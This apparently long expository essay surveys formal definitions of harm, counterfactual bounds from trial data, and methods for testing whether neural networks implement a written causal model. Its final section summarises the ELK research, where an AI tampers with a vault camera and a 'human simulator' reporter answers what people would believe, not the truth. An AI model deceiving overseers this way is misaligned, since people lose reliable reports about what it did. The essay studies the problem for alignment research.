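The main example is an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead. It would hit that car in 8 seconds, but its designers assume that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to react to an alert. The car therefore steers into the safety fence, and Bob is mildly injured. The utility is 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence, and 0 if he hits the stationary car. The model has one variable for steering into the fence, one for hitting the fence, and one for hitting the stationary car.

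If the default utility is 1, H1 holds. H2 also holds, because Bob would be unhurt if the car didn't steer into the fence and we held fixed that it doesn't hit the stationary car. The car therefore harmed him. H3 fails because without the steering he would in fact have hit the stationary car, so the harm isn't strict. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved safely. If the modeller adds "alert Bob" as a possible action and accepts his claim, the car strictly harmed him.

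The definition from Richens and colleagues gives similar results through a different calculation. If the default is not to intervene, the harm is max(0, 0 − 0.5) = 0. If the default is to alert Bob, and he is right about his driving, the harm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The two accounts differ more in cases of preemption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so the simple shortfall is 0. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. Without the heart attack he would then have lived, so by their definition the heart attack harmed him. Richens and colleagues can get the same result with an extended version of their formula, which counts only effects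 along chosen causal paths.

Both accounts can separate harm from failure to help. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them. He isn't harmed if the default action is for Batman to keep the clubs, or if the default utility is Robin's utility without them. Beckers and colleagues point out that a waiter who gets no tip may be harmed in the United States, where tips are expected, but not in much of Europe.

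Now suppose a thief robs Robin because he has no golf club to defend himself with. Beckers and colleagues say Batman harmed Robin by keeping the clubs, because this caused Robin to end up worse off than the default, in which he has no clubs but keeps his money. Richens and colleagues say Batman only failed to benefit him. Beckers and colleagues treat harm as morally neutral, since a forest fire can harm people too, and they criticize Richens and colleagues for mixing harm with blame.

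### What each side objects to

Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never count as harmful. If a doctor prescribes the standard medicine, which is the default, and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction, the shortfall is still 0. Richens and colleagues would choose "no treatment" as the default for this question but, according to their critics, give no general rule for choosing a default or a causal path. The same complaint applies to default utilities, since Beckers and colleagues also decline to give a rule for choosing them.

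Beckers and colleagues' own definition has trouble with a case in which an officer commands two soldiers, one of them a spy who does the opposite of what he is told. The victim dies either way, because the loyal soldier shoots if the officer gives the order to shoot, and the spy shoots if he doesn't. Suppose the officer gives no order. If we hold fixed that the loyal soldier doesn't shoot, an order would have saved the victim, because the spy wouldn't have shot either. The officer's silence so counts as a cause of the death, which Beckers and colleagues admit is hard to believe. They set the case aside as a problem for theories of causation in general.

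Checking all the variables that could be held fixed also becomes impractical in large models. Richens and colleagues note that the rival definition can't handle their drug model, in which dose and symptoms vary continuously. Beckers and colleagues suggest simplifying a large model before judging harm in it.

That suggestion creates a problem for causal abstraction. Suppose a modeller simplifies the car example by dropping the variables for hitting the fence and hitting the stationary car. The smaller model makes the same predictions about Bob's injuries for every intervention on its remaining variables. But "doesn't hit the stationary car" can no longer be held fixed, so H2 fails and Bob's injuries no longer count as harm. A high-level model can thus be causally consistent with a more detailed one and still differ from it on what counts as harm.

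### The dispute over the baseline

Bradley concluded from such examples that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. Others have kept the concept and looked for a better baseline. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) defends a historical baseline, on which an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than she was before. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) had already discussed historical worsening as a rival to counterfactual comparison in law.

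| Case | Default action | Default utility | Historical baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car steers into the fence | 0 if the default is not to intervene, 0.5 if it is to alert Bob | Harm, and strict harm if alerting Bob was possible | Harm |
| The heart attack comes before the cannonball | 0, or 1 along the direct path | Strict harm | Harm |
| Batman keeps the clubs | 0 | No harm | No harm |
| Batman keeps the clubs and a thief robs Robin | 0 | Strict harm | Depends on whether keeping the clubs caused the robbery |

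The historical baseline probably fits most people's reactions to the first three cases, and a person's earlier condition is easier to establish than what would otherwise have happened to her. But suppose a nurse secretly stops a patient's medicine just as she begins to recover. The patient is no worse off than before, because she stays as ill as she was, yet many people would say the nurse harmed her. Zhou argues that the flaws critics find in the historical account are not fatal, but a modeller who uses it should include stories like this one when collecting people's judgements.

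Zhou also leaves the theory of causation open and relies on common-sense judgements about causes. That is reasonable in philosophy, but a structural causal model needs a function. One way to supply a function that comes close to Zhou's account is to use the definition from Beckers and colleagues and set the default utility to the person's earlier well-being.

Another choice is whether harm means being worse off overall or only in some respect. Zhou uses the second sense, so even the surgeon harms her patient by leaving a wound. In a similar case from Beckers and colleagues, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. By their definition, the rescue isn't harmful if the only alternative is letting Betty drown. If the model also allows a rescue without a broken arm, the verdict depends on whether the default outcome is that Betty is safe and unhurt or that she drowns.

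People also choose baselines that suit them. Suppose an AI system overlooks an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the result with what a human doctor would have found. The hospital replies that the system is better than doctors on average, so the result should be compared with those that the policy of using it could have produced.

### Two models with the same survival rates

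Suppose everybody has agreed on a default of no treatment and on a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death. In a large trial, half of the patients survive with treatment and half survive without it. Two causal models fit this result exactly. In both, a noise term worth 1 or 0 with equal probability determines whether an untreated patient lives:

| Noise term | Untreated | Treated, if treatment makes no difference | Treated, if treatment reverses every outcome |
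|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lives | Lives | Dies |
| 0 | Dies | Dies | Lives |

Expected harm is 0 in the first model and 0.5 in the second. A larger trial wouldn't distinguish them, because each patient is either treated or untreated, and both models predict 50% survival in each group. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the same example with visitors to a website. If half of them click whichever of two designs they are shown, switching designs may affect nobody, or it may make half the visitors start clicking and the other half stop.

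Such data still set limits. Let $p_0$ be the survival rate without treatment and $p_1$ the rate with it. Then

$$\max(0,\ p_0 - p_1) \ \le\ \text{expected harm} \ \le\ \min(p_0,\ 1 - p_1)$$

If treatment lowers survival by ten percentage points, it must harm at least 10% of patients. The upper limit holds because every harmed patient belongs to two groups, those who would live untreated and those who would die treated, so the number harmed can't exceed the size of the smaller group. For the trial above, the limits are 0 and 0.5. For both treatments of Richens and colleagues, they are 0 and 0.2, so the estimates of 0 and 0.1 come from the description of how each treatment works, not from survival rates.

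Further assumptions or data can narrow the range for the 50% trial:

| What the researcher adds | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 0.5 |
| Treatment never kills anyone who would have lived | 0 |
| Outcomes with and without treatment are independent | 0.25 |
| Survival is 90% for carriers of a gene and 10% for others, treated or not | 0 to 0.1 |
| Treatment lowers carriers' survival from 90% to 10% and does the reverse for others | 0.4 to 0.5 |
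| Everyone survives if patients choose for themselves | 0.5 |

The second and third rows are assumptions about the same patient in two situations, only one of which can happen. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) calls such assumptions untestable even in principle. A modeller might defend them using knowledge of the biology, but the second row in effect assumes the answer.

The gene helps because a researcher can calculate the limits separately for carriers and others and then average them. In the fifth row, half the patients are carriers, and the harm is between 0.8 and 0.9 among carriers and between 0 and 0.1 among the others. Kallus proves that this method gives the narrowest range the data allow. The range shrinks to a single number only if, in practically every group of patients, the outcome is certain either with treatment or without it. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate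 via Partitioning* (2025) shows that dividing the patients into two well-chosen groups is enough to reach either end of the narrowest range.

She doesn't always need an exact figure, because a lower limit above 0 already implies some harm, as *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) notes. The rejoinder also illustrates the idea behind the last row with an example in which an analyst has both a trial and records of people who chose for themselves. Suppose half the patients choose treatment, half refuse it, and everyone lives. Since only half of all patients live when treated, treatment would kill those who refused it. This inference holds only if the trial and the records describe the same kind of patients and being free to choose doesn't itself affect survival.

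### Giving up the individual comparison

Sawant and Stensrud would avoid the problem by using interventionist harm, which exists if a treatment has lower expected utility than the standard one. An ordinary trial can measure this. They also argue that counting harmed individuals can lead to circular choices, and give an invented example with three ways of managing tuberculosis. They rank the outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

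| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 of patients die (rank 1), and 5/6 keep a latent infection (rank 4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (rank 2), and 1/2 recover with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop some drug resistance (rank 3), and 1/6 recover without side effects (rank 6) |

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a change helps at least as many patients as it harms could keep cycling from nothing to strong antibiotics, to weak ones, and back to nothing. The average rank is 3.5 for all three options, so interventionist harm does not distinguish between them if the ranks serve as utilities.

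The cycle arises because the rule doesn't account for how much better or worse each patient fares, and because it changes the default with every switch. With a fixed default, the weighted score from Richens and colleagues gives each treatment a single score, so it can't produce a cycle. Interventionist harm also has a drawback, because it rates the two treatments with 80% survival as equally good. Anyone who thinks it is worse for a doctor to kill one patient than to fail to save another needs the comparison between individuals, even though trials can't fully measure it.

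### What to fix before a test

The writer of a high-level model of harm should settle four things before testing a network:

1. **The default.** She has to name the action or the level of utility with which she compares the result. For the surgeon, it could be no operation or the operation that another competent surgeon would have performed.
2. **The utility.** She needs a number for each outcome, or separate numbers for pain and bodily function if a single well-being variable proves ambiguous. She should also specify whether harm is overall or in some respect.
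3. **Whose welfare counts.** An operation on a living donor may harm the donor and save the recipient. Beckers and colleagues warn that adding up individual harms, weighted by their probabilities, isn't always appropriate.
4. **The noise terms.** She has to specify what stays the same about a person when the action changes, because this determines what would have happened to her.

If the model uses actual causation, she should also list the variables that a modeller may hold fixed, since leaving one out can change the verdict.

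Neither formal definition treats consent or intention specially. Suppose a surgeon saves a patient's life with an operation she refused. If the utility measures only health and the default is no operation, the operation causes no harm. A modeller who thinks the surgeon harmed the patient can include control over her own body in the utility. A modeller who thinks the surgeon wronged her without harming her can put consent in a separate model of wrongdoing.

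With these choices made, the model can give a prediction that a network could fail. Let $D$ be 1 if the patient would have lived under the default and 0 if not, let $Y$ record in the same way whether she actually lives, and let harm be $\max(0, D - Y)$. In the base story, a patient dies during an operation, and the text states that she would have died without it. In the source story, another patient survives an operation that she didn't need:

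| | $D$ | $Y$ | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base story | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source story | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Base story with $D$ from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Base story with $Y$ from the source | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Neither story contains harm, but the model predicts harm when the experimenter copies $D$ into the base story. If the location held only the source story's verdict or its actual outcome, the answer would stay at "no harm". The stories have to state what would have happened without the operation. If the text reported only that half of such patients survive with or without it, the value of $D$ would depend on noise terms that the text doesn't specify. For a patient who died, $D$ would be 0 under the model in which treatment has no effect and 1 under the model in which it reverses every outcome.

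## Checking whether a written model is good enough

The model of harm built from $D$ and $Y$ makes a prediction that a network can fail to match. A mismatch is evidence about the network's concept of harm only if the model describes the human concept reasonably well, and a match is informative only if a wrong model would have failed the test. Before examining the network's internals, the researcher should compare her model with people's judgements and with rival models. She should then limit which alignment maps she will allow before she searches for one.

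### Comparing the model with people's judgements

*A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (2021), by Tobias Gerstenberg and his colleagues, shows how to make the first comparison. In their model, people decide whether ball A caused ball B to go through a gate by imagining what B would have done without A. Some participants watched clips of collisions and judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A. Others judged whether A caused or prevented the result. The two kinds of judgement matched very closely.

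The researchers also made pairs of clips in which the balls moved in exactly the same way, but something else in the scene changed what would have happened without A. People's causal judgements differed sharply within these pairs, and a model that uses only what actually happened cannot reproduce that difference.

The same design would work for harm. The researcher writes her model from one set of stories and holds back a second set. For the second set, she asks one group of people whether the patient would have lived without the operation, and another group whether the surgeon harmed the patient. Some stories should come in pairs. The patient dies during surgery in both, but in one the patient had a tumour that would have killed her within a week, and in the other a harmless cyst. The model predicts harm only in the story about the cyst.

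To interpret the share of matching answers, a researcher needs to compare it with the score of a trivial guess and the best realistic score. Suppose most people see harm in 70 of the 100 stories set aside. A model that always answers "harm" would match 70. Suppose also that she divides her participants into two halves, and the majority verdicts of the halves agree on 90 stories. She can't expect any model to do much better than 90, so a model that matches 80 has covered about half the distance between the two scores.

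She should also look at which stories the model gets wrong. If most of them describe operations that the patient had refused, the model probably needs a variable for consent. After adding it, she needs new stories to check the model again, because she used the old ones to revise it.

Billiard balls are an easy case because physics largely determines what B would have done without A. For a story about surgery, the researcher should ask people which default they had in mind, or state it in the question.

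### Writing rivals that give the same answers

A model can match every verdict and still be wrong about how people or networks reach those verdicts. The researcher should therefore write at least one rival model that gives the same verdict on every story, then look for an exchange on which the two models differ.

Suppose an injury is wrongful if the patient was hurt and either she hadn't consented or the surgeon was careless. One model first works out whether the surgeon was at fault:

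fault = no consent OR careless

wrongful = hurt AND fault

A rival works out two kinds of wrongful injury separately:

unconsented injury = hurt AND no consent

careless injury = hurt AND careless

wrongful = unconsented injury OR careless injury

The three yes-or-no inputs make eight kinds of story, and the models agree on all eight. They disagree about what happens when an experimenter copies their intermediate variables from one story to another. In both exchanges below, the surgeon is careful throughout:

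| Base story | Source story | Verdict after copying "fault" | Verdict after copying "unconsented injury" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurt, with consent | Unhurt, no consent | Wrongful | Not wrongful |
| Unhurt, with consent | Hurt, no consent | Not wrongful | Wrongful |

In the first row, the source story has a surgeon at fault but no injury. Copying the fault into a story with an injury makes the injury wrongful. Under the rival model, there is nothing to copy, because nobody was hurt without consent in either story.

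The rival also shows how well a wrong model can score. The eight stories make 64 ordered pairs of base and source. If a location in the network holds "unconsented injury" and the researcher believes it holds "fault", the network's output will still match her prediction on 44 of the pairs. Her interchange intervention accuracy would be 69%, although nothing in the network represents fault.

No list of rival models is complete. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, because one can always add useless steps. It is more practical to start with rivals that somebody would defend, such as the separate drafts that experts or philosophers produced.

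### Limiting the alignment map

Rival models predict different results for exchanges, but the alignment map determines what an exchange does to the network. A researcher who can choose any map can make both models pass.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this for the form of causal abstraction that researchers usually test, in which the values exchanged come from other inputs. Their theorem covers any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

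1. Someone could in principle list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
3. In every layer, some state of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

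The proof relies on a network having far more possible states than inputs. During an exchange, the map combines parts of the activity from two inputs and translates the combination back into a state of the network. An unrestricted map can translate each combination into any unused state, including one from which the later layers give the answer the algorithm predicts.

Suppose the researcher copies the missing consent from the robber's story into the surgeon's, and her model predicts "harm". A suitable map translates that combination into a network state that leads to "harm", but if a rival model predicts "no harm", another map translates it into a state that leads to "no harm". Each map is in effect a table with an entry for every exchange, and its answers come from the written model, not from anything the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe the construction as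 a form of extreme overfitting.

The theorem shows that such maps exist, but it doesn't show that a computer can find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of map. The simplest assigns whole units to variables. A linear map uses weighted sums of units, like the sum that represented consent in an earlier example. The most flexible is a neural network that can run in both directions.

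The first tests gave small networks the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, the score of the model that checks each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, but with non-linear maps it was almost perfect in all three layers. A researcher's conclusion about whether the third layer still holds the results of the two checks would therefore depend on the map. The non-linear maps also reached over 80% on an untrained network with random connection strengths.

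Another of their tasks has the same logical structure as the two models of wrongful injury. With linear maps, the equivalent of the "fault" model scored higher than its rival, especially in later layers, where the rival's accuracy fell towards 50%. With the most flexible maps, the difference disappeared because both models scored almost perfectly.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models, using the Pythia family, which was published with copies saved at many stages of training. In one example of the task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and it has to name Juana as the recipient. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the two names appear. Of the four models tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the researchers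 reached 100% accuracy on the abstraction test for untrained models of all four sizes, which could not do the task at all.

Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that linear maps reveal what the network really does, but they say they can't justify it formally, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

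Researchers face the non-linear representation dilemma when they decide how complex a map to allow between a written model and a network. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, but once they allow more complex maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers debated the same question about probes earlier and never settled it.

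### Replies to the dilemma

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. In their view, a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, if some map gives an experimenter the control that the algorithm describes. But they think some true claims of this kind don't explain much. A good explanation also helps us predict what the system will do on untried inputs or after further training.

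Their example is a child who sees two shapes and two faces and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If she does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with a pair of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, the algorithm described only her behaviour on shapes and faces. The equivalent test for a network that judges whether a price lies between two numbers would be a price in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Jing Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how language models behaved on such variations.

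One experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. They trained the map on sentences with one set of names and scored it on sentences with entirely different names. For the untrained model with 410 million adjustable numbers, they could no longer find a map that worked. For the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps scored fairly high. The earlier perfect score on the untrained model had apparently depended on using the same names to train and score the map.

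This handles the most extreme cases but leaves open which map to use. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between kinds of system and task, and they give no general rule. They offer some evidence for starting with linear maps. Researchers have found non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences, but Geiger and colleagues knew of no example of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable that way. Researchers could still find one if they look harder, since most have looked only with linear maps.

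For a test of harm, the researcher could therefore proceed as follows:

1. Choose the kind of map, the number of dimensions and the layers before seeing any scores.
2. Keep back stories with new names, settings and kinds of injury, and use only these for the final score.
3. Run the same search on a copy of the network with random connection strengths.
4. Run it for the rival models too.

An accuracy of 90% is weak evidence if the untrained copy also reaches 85%, because the search can then achieve most of that accuracy without anything the network learned in training. It is much better evidence if the untrained copy stays near 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no answers. This control is useful even with linear maps, since Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which such methods scored above chance on random networks.

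### Reading a low score

A low score can come from the human model, the map or the network. The other checks help to tell these apart:

| What the researcher finds | Most likely source of the low score |
|---|---|
| The network's ordinary answers differ from people's | The network, which hasn't learned to apply the concept |
| The model also disagrees with people on new stories | The human model |
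| A rival with the same outputs scores much higher | The steps in the human model, at least as an account of this network |
| The search also fails on a network trained to follow the model | The map or the search for it |
| The score is high for some kinds of story and low for others | A network that uses different methods for different stories |

In the third row, the human model may be right about people despite its low score. People may decide on fault first, while the network detects unconsented and careless injuries separately. The low score would then show that the network works differently from people.

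When a search finds no good map, it is easy to wrongly blame the written model. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the smallest Pythia model, the map did not improve between about steps 4,000 and 6,000, then improved suddenly. Someone who stopped training at step 5,000 would have reported that no good map existed.

In experiments with pairs of objects, one high-level model, whose only intermediate variable was a copy of the first object, stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. The network's activity seemed to contain the information, because 1,280,000 different inputs all produced different states. A map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but one trained on the full training set couldn't exceed 55% even on its training data. The researchers concluded that the map was probably too small to store the complicated function required.

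Scores in the middle are the hardest to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether 70% means that a model is mostly right or completely misleading. The wrong model of wrongful injury reached 69%, so we can't tell from the score alone. It helps to know which inputs the exchanges fail on.

### Combining models that hold on different inputs

Earlier researchers looked for the largest set of inputs on which a model passed every exchange, so a single failure disqualified a set. Pîslar and colleagues allow some failures and assign different inputs to different models. For addition, a combined model might start by adding the first two numbers when the first number is small, and the last two when it is larger.

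Their method builds a graph for each candidate model, in which every input is a point. For each pair of inputs, the experimenter makes the exchange in both directions. The line between the two points gets a weight of 1 if the network matches the model both times, 0.5 if it matches once, and 0 if it never does. The accuracy of a group of $n$ inputs is the average weight:

$$\mathrm{accuracy} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}$$

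If three inputs have weights of 1, 1 and 0.5 between them, their accuracy is 2.5/3, or about 0.83. The computer then builds the combined model in four steps:

1. Set the lowest accuracy that is acceptable.
2. For each model, start with the inputs that have the best connections, and add more for as long as the group's accuracy stays high enough.
3. Give the largest of these groups to its model, remove its inputs and repeat.
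4. Assign any inputs left over to a trivial model, such as the whole-sum model for addition.

The combined model's coverage, which Pîslar and colleagues call its strength, is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. If every input is assigned to the trivial model, accuracy is perfect but coverage is zero. Assigning every input to one informative model gives full coverage but may produce many failures.

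Combinations of models were tested on layer 7 of the GPT-2 small network that adds three numbers. When the required accuracy was 90% or more, combinations covered more of the 1,000 possible inputs than the models in them did alone. When it was only 80%, all the models did equally well.

They also trained GPT-2 small to evaluate logical expressions such as NOT (NOT X AND Y). One can work from the inside outwards, or first move the outer NOT inwards, which turns this expression into X OR NOT Y. There are only 64 possible inputs. In layer 10, these were the results when Pîslar and colleagues required every exchange within a group to succeed:

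| Model | Share of inputs covered |
|---|---|
| Any of the single models in these combinations | 50% or less |
| The value of X, combined with its value after the NOT in front of it | 75% |
| The NOT in front of X, combined with the value of X after both NOTs | 88% |

In these models, a NOT may also be absent. At a required accuracy of 80%, each model on its own covered all 64 inputs, even though the models describe different stages of the calculation. A low threshold can therefore make competing models look equally good.

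A combined model of harm might judge surgery by whether consent is missing and assaults by whether there is physical injury. The network could really work this way, and perhaps people do too. But the method is weak for such a concept because it scores a group only on exchanges within that group. If the surgeon's story and the robber's story belong to different groups, the score never includes an exchange between them, which is the one we first wanted to test.

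The other weakness is that Pîslar and colleagues used the same exchanges to choose the groups and to score them. They could test every pair because their tasks have few inputs. Nobody can list every story about harm, so a researcher needs a rule that assigns a new story to a group, such as "medical treatment" or "violence". She should write the rule down and test it on stories that weren't used to find it. Without such a rule, a combined model can become a list of exceptions that fits the old stories but can't predict anything about new ones.

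### Which concepts researchers have tested

The human models that researchers have tested so far came mostly from the tasks themselves:

| Task | Intermediate variable in the human model | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | The sum of two of them | The definition of addition |
| Comparing two pairs of objects | Whether each pair matches | The rule that defines the right answer |
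| Evaluating a logical expression | The value of one part | The rules of logic |
| Naming who received a gift | The order of the two names | The sentence template |
| Answering what a character believes | Who saw which change | The story template |

In the last row, Prakash and colleagues still had to discover the language model's method, but they knew the correct belief in each story before they began because their stories specified who could see what. In all five tasks, a short program can generate the inputs, the right answers and the value of every intermediate variable. Any disagreement about the written model is therefore about how the network works, not about what addition or matching means.

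Geiger and colleagues list a wider range of abstract variables that researchers have looked for in language models, mostly with linear maps. Besides arithmetic and abstract reasoning, the list includes sentence structure, factual recall, the state of a board game, sentiment and the truth of statements. Sentiment is probably the closest to a contested everyday concept, since readers can disagree about whether a review is positive. Nothing on the list concerns harm, personhood or whether an object remains the same object after its parts are replaced.

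The list only gives examples, so somebody may already have tested one of these concepts. Still, none of the tests described here started from a human model of a contested concept, checked it against people's counterfactual judgements and then looked for its variables in a network. The restaurant reviews that Abraham and colleagues collected partly fit this description, because people labelled both the separate aspects and the overall rating. But the researchers chose the four aspects in advance, and noise isn't a contested concept, even when readers disagree about how noisy a restaurant is.

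## What a written model leaves unsolved in ontology identification

A researcher could write a model of harm, check it against people's judgements and find its variables in a network, but she would have tested them only on stories that people understand. A more capable AI system might act on facts that nobody else knows, and people could not check its verdicts then. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how people could still get truthful answers from such a system.

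### A guarded diamond and two reporters

In their example, an AI system operates the machinery of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The system predicts what the security camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But the system has to take the tampering into account to predict that video correctly, so information about the tampering is somewhere inside it.

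Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads its internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can supply reliable answers only for simple situations, and two very different reporters would get all of those right:

- The **direct translator** converts the AI's variables into human ones. If the AI represents what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the diamond and checks whether its position is inside the vault.
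- The **human simulator** takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when people most need the truth. If the people who write the training answers make a mistake, the human simulator fits those answers better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces the mistake.

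The direct translator is an alignment map from the AI to a human model. Christiano and colleagues assume that the human model is a Bayes net, like the ones Mascaro and colleagues built with medical experts. A reader questioned whether this is a reasonable account of human reasoning, but Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets only as a simple test case, for both the person and the AI. They expect real AI systems to reason in messier ways, and they reject any training method that could fail even in the simple case. Assuming that people have a variable for the diamond's location causes few problems, but for a concept like harm, somebody has to write the human model first.

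### The AI may have no matching part

Christiano and colleagues try several ways of getting better training answers. One is to let a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, since the operator knows what really happened. Another is to have AI assistants teach people more about the world. The most ambitious is to search for the changes to the human Bayes net that would most improve its predictions, and have people adopt them.

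The last method fails if the best net for prediction has no variables for "diamond" or "robber". People could then use it to predict videos but not to answer questions about diamonds. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. An AI system might represent atoms where people think of solid objects, or it might predict a society's future from the way ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's variables aren't just more or less detailed versions of human ones and people wouldn't recognize them as concepts.

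Even when the human variable is a function of the AI's variables, that function may be very long. Each layer between atoms and people in a room makes the direct translator more complicated, but the human simulator only needs to be as complicated as a person's model. A training method that favors simple reporters can therefore wrongly select the human simulator.

The harm model from earlier could fail for a simpler reason. Its variable $D$ records whether the patient would have lived without the operation, and a system that predicts only what will happen may never compute that. An experimenter would then have no value of $D$ to copy, though she might still find a map that passes her test if she allowed very flexible maps.

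The report's best reply is that people might recognize the right correspondence once they saw it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our own world. Writing the code might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but matching its parts to familiar things might take only a few, because the correct match would "click into place". But they aren't satisfied with this hope and want a description of how people would tell a correct correspondence from an incorrect one.

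A written causal model supplies part of that description. A correct correspondence has to be causally consistent on cases not used to find it, and a researcher can check this without relying on a feeling of recognition. However, some incorrect correspondences will also pass this check.

Some evidence also suggests that severe mismatches are not the usual case. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word could mean. Neural networks also contain many representations that people can interpret, and different networks seem to develop similar ones. This evidence is encouraging for concepts like "dog", but it may not extend to harm or to systems that understand much more than people do. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification made up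 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty of their problem.

### A matching part may track what people would think

The AI may also have a variable that matches the human one on every familiar case because it represents what people believe. This is a realistic possibility, since Prakash and colleagues found that a language model tracks what characters in a story believe.

Here a causal model does better than a list of correct answers. Suppose the researcher's model says that the diamond and any tampering together determine the video. She runs the SmartVault's predictor on a case in which the diamond is in place, and overwrites one location with its activity from a case in which a thief openly took the diamond. She does this once with a working camera and once with a camera that replays yesterday's recording:

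| What the location holds | Predicted video, working camera | Predicted video, replayed recording |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is there | Empty pedestal | Diamond |
| Whether the camera will show a diamond | Empty pedestal | Empty pedestal |
| What a viewer will conclude from the finished video | Diamond | Diamond |

A viewer's opinion comes after the video, so changing the opinion doesn't change the video. The other two variables give different results only when the camera is replaying a recording. The researcher can therefore distinguish all three, even though each would give the right answer in every case without tampering.

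The test works because she understands replayed recordings. If a variable tracked the diamond except when someone used a trick unknown to people, it would give the same results as the first row. To expose it, she would need an example of such a trick and the correct answer for it, and she has neither.

Christiano and colleagues find a similar limit when training a reporter. They consider penalizing reporters that are complicated, slow, or dependent on the last stages of the AI's calculation, where the predicted video appears. The last penalty seems promising because the human simulator needs the video and the direct translator doesn't, but it can fail if a robber first makes the camera permanently show the diamond, and then steals it only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter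 that only predicts what people will believe would therefore answer from an earlier stage of the calculation than an honest one, and the penalty would favour it.

They also suggest comparing a reporter's answers across many situations. If two situations are almost identical but tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably simulating people. A reporter could also learn to look consistent, although they consider this counterexample far from watertight. At the time, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the worst case has a solution.

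### The written model may give no verdict

A person writes a model of harm with certain cases in mind. Suppose an AI system replaces a patient's failing brain cells, one by one, with tiny machines that do the same job. The model wasn't written for this case, but it will probably return an answer anyway, because a function gives an output for any input it accepts. Nothing marks that answer as less reliable than the others.

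Christiano and colleagues reply by restricting the problem. In what they call narrow elicitation, a reporter must be right only about questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what had happened. They illustrate the restriction with several odd cases:

- Someone replaces a chair with an identical one, all at once or piece by piece. People may disagree about whether it is the same chair, but it is clearly false that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it.
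- Tiny machines in Bob's brain affect which number he picks at random. "He picked it at random" is an acceptable explanation. If a machine makes him say that Paris is the capital of France, "he learned it at school" is clearly false.
- People who believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu ask about ten guests who fell ill after a party. If the guests have flu, the reporter should say that miasma was present, because the word refers to whatever really causes such outbreaks. If someone poisoned them, it should not.

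In the first case, Christiano and colleagues replace a question about identity with one about history, much as the variable "origin" did for the two coins. If a reporter gets the history right, people can apply whichever criterion of sameness they prefer.

They think narrow elicitation may be enough for safety, because people can settle the hard questions later if AI systems keep them safe and give them time to learn. They sketch a procedure in which a person judges only the next 24 hours and leaves further decisions to her next-day self, who does the same. She might prefer a future self who has eaten to one who has missed a meal, and she doesn't need a theory of the good life to judge that. Over one day, the three models of a person would nearly always identify the same person as that future self.

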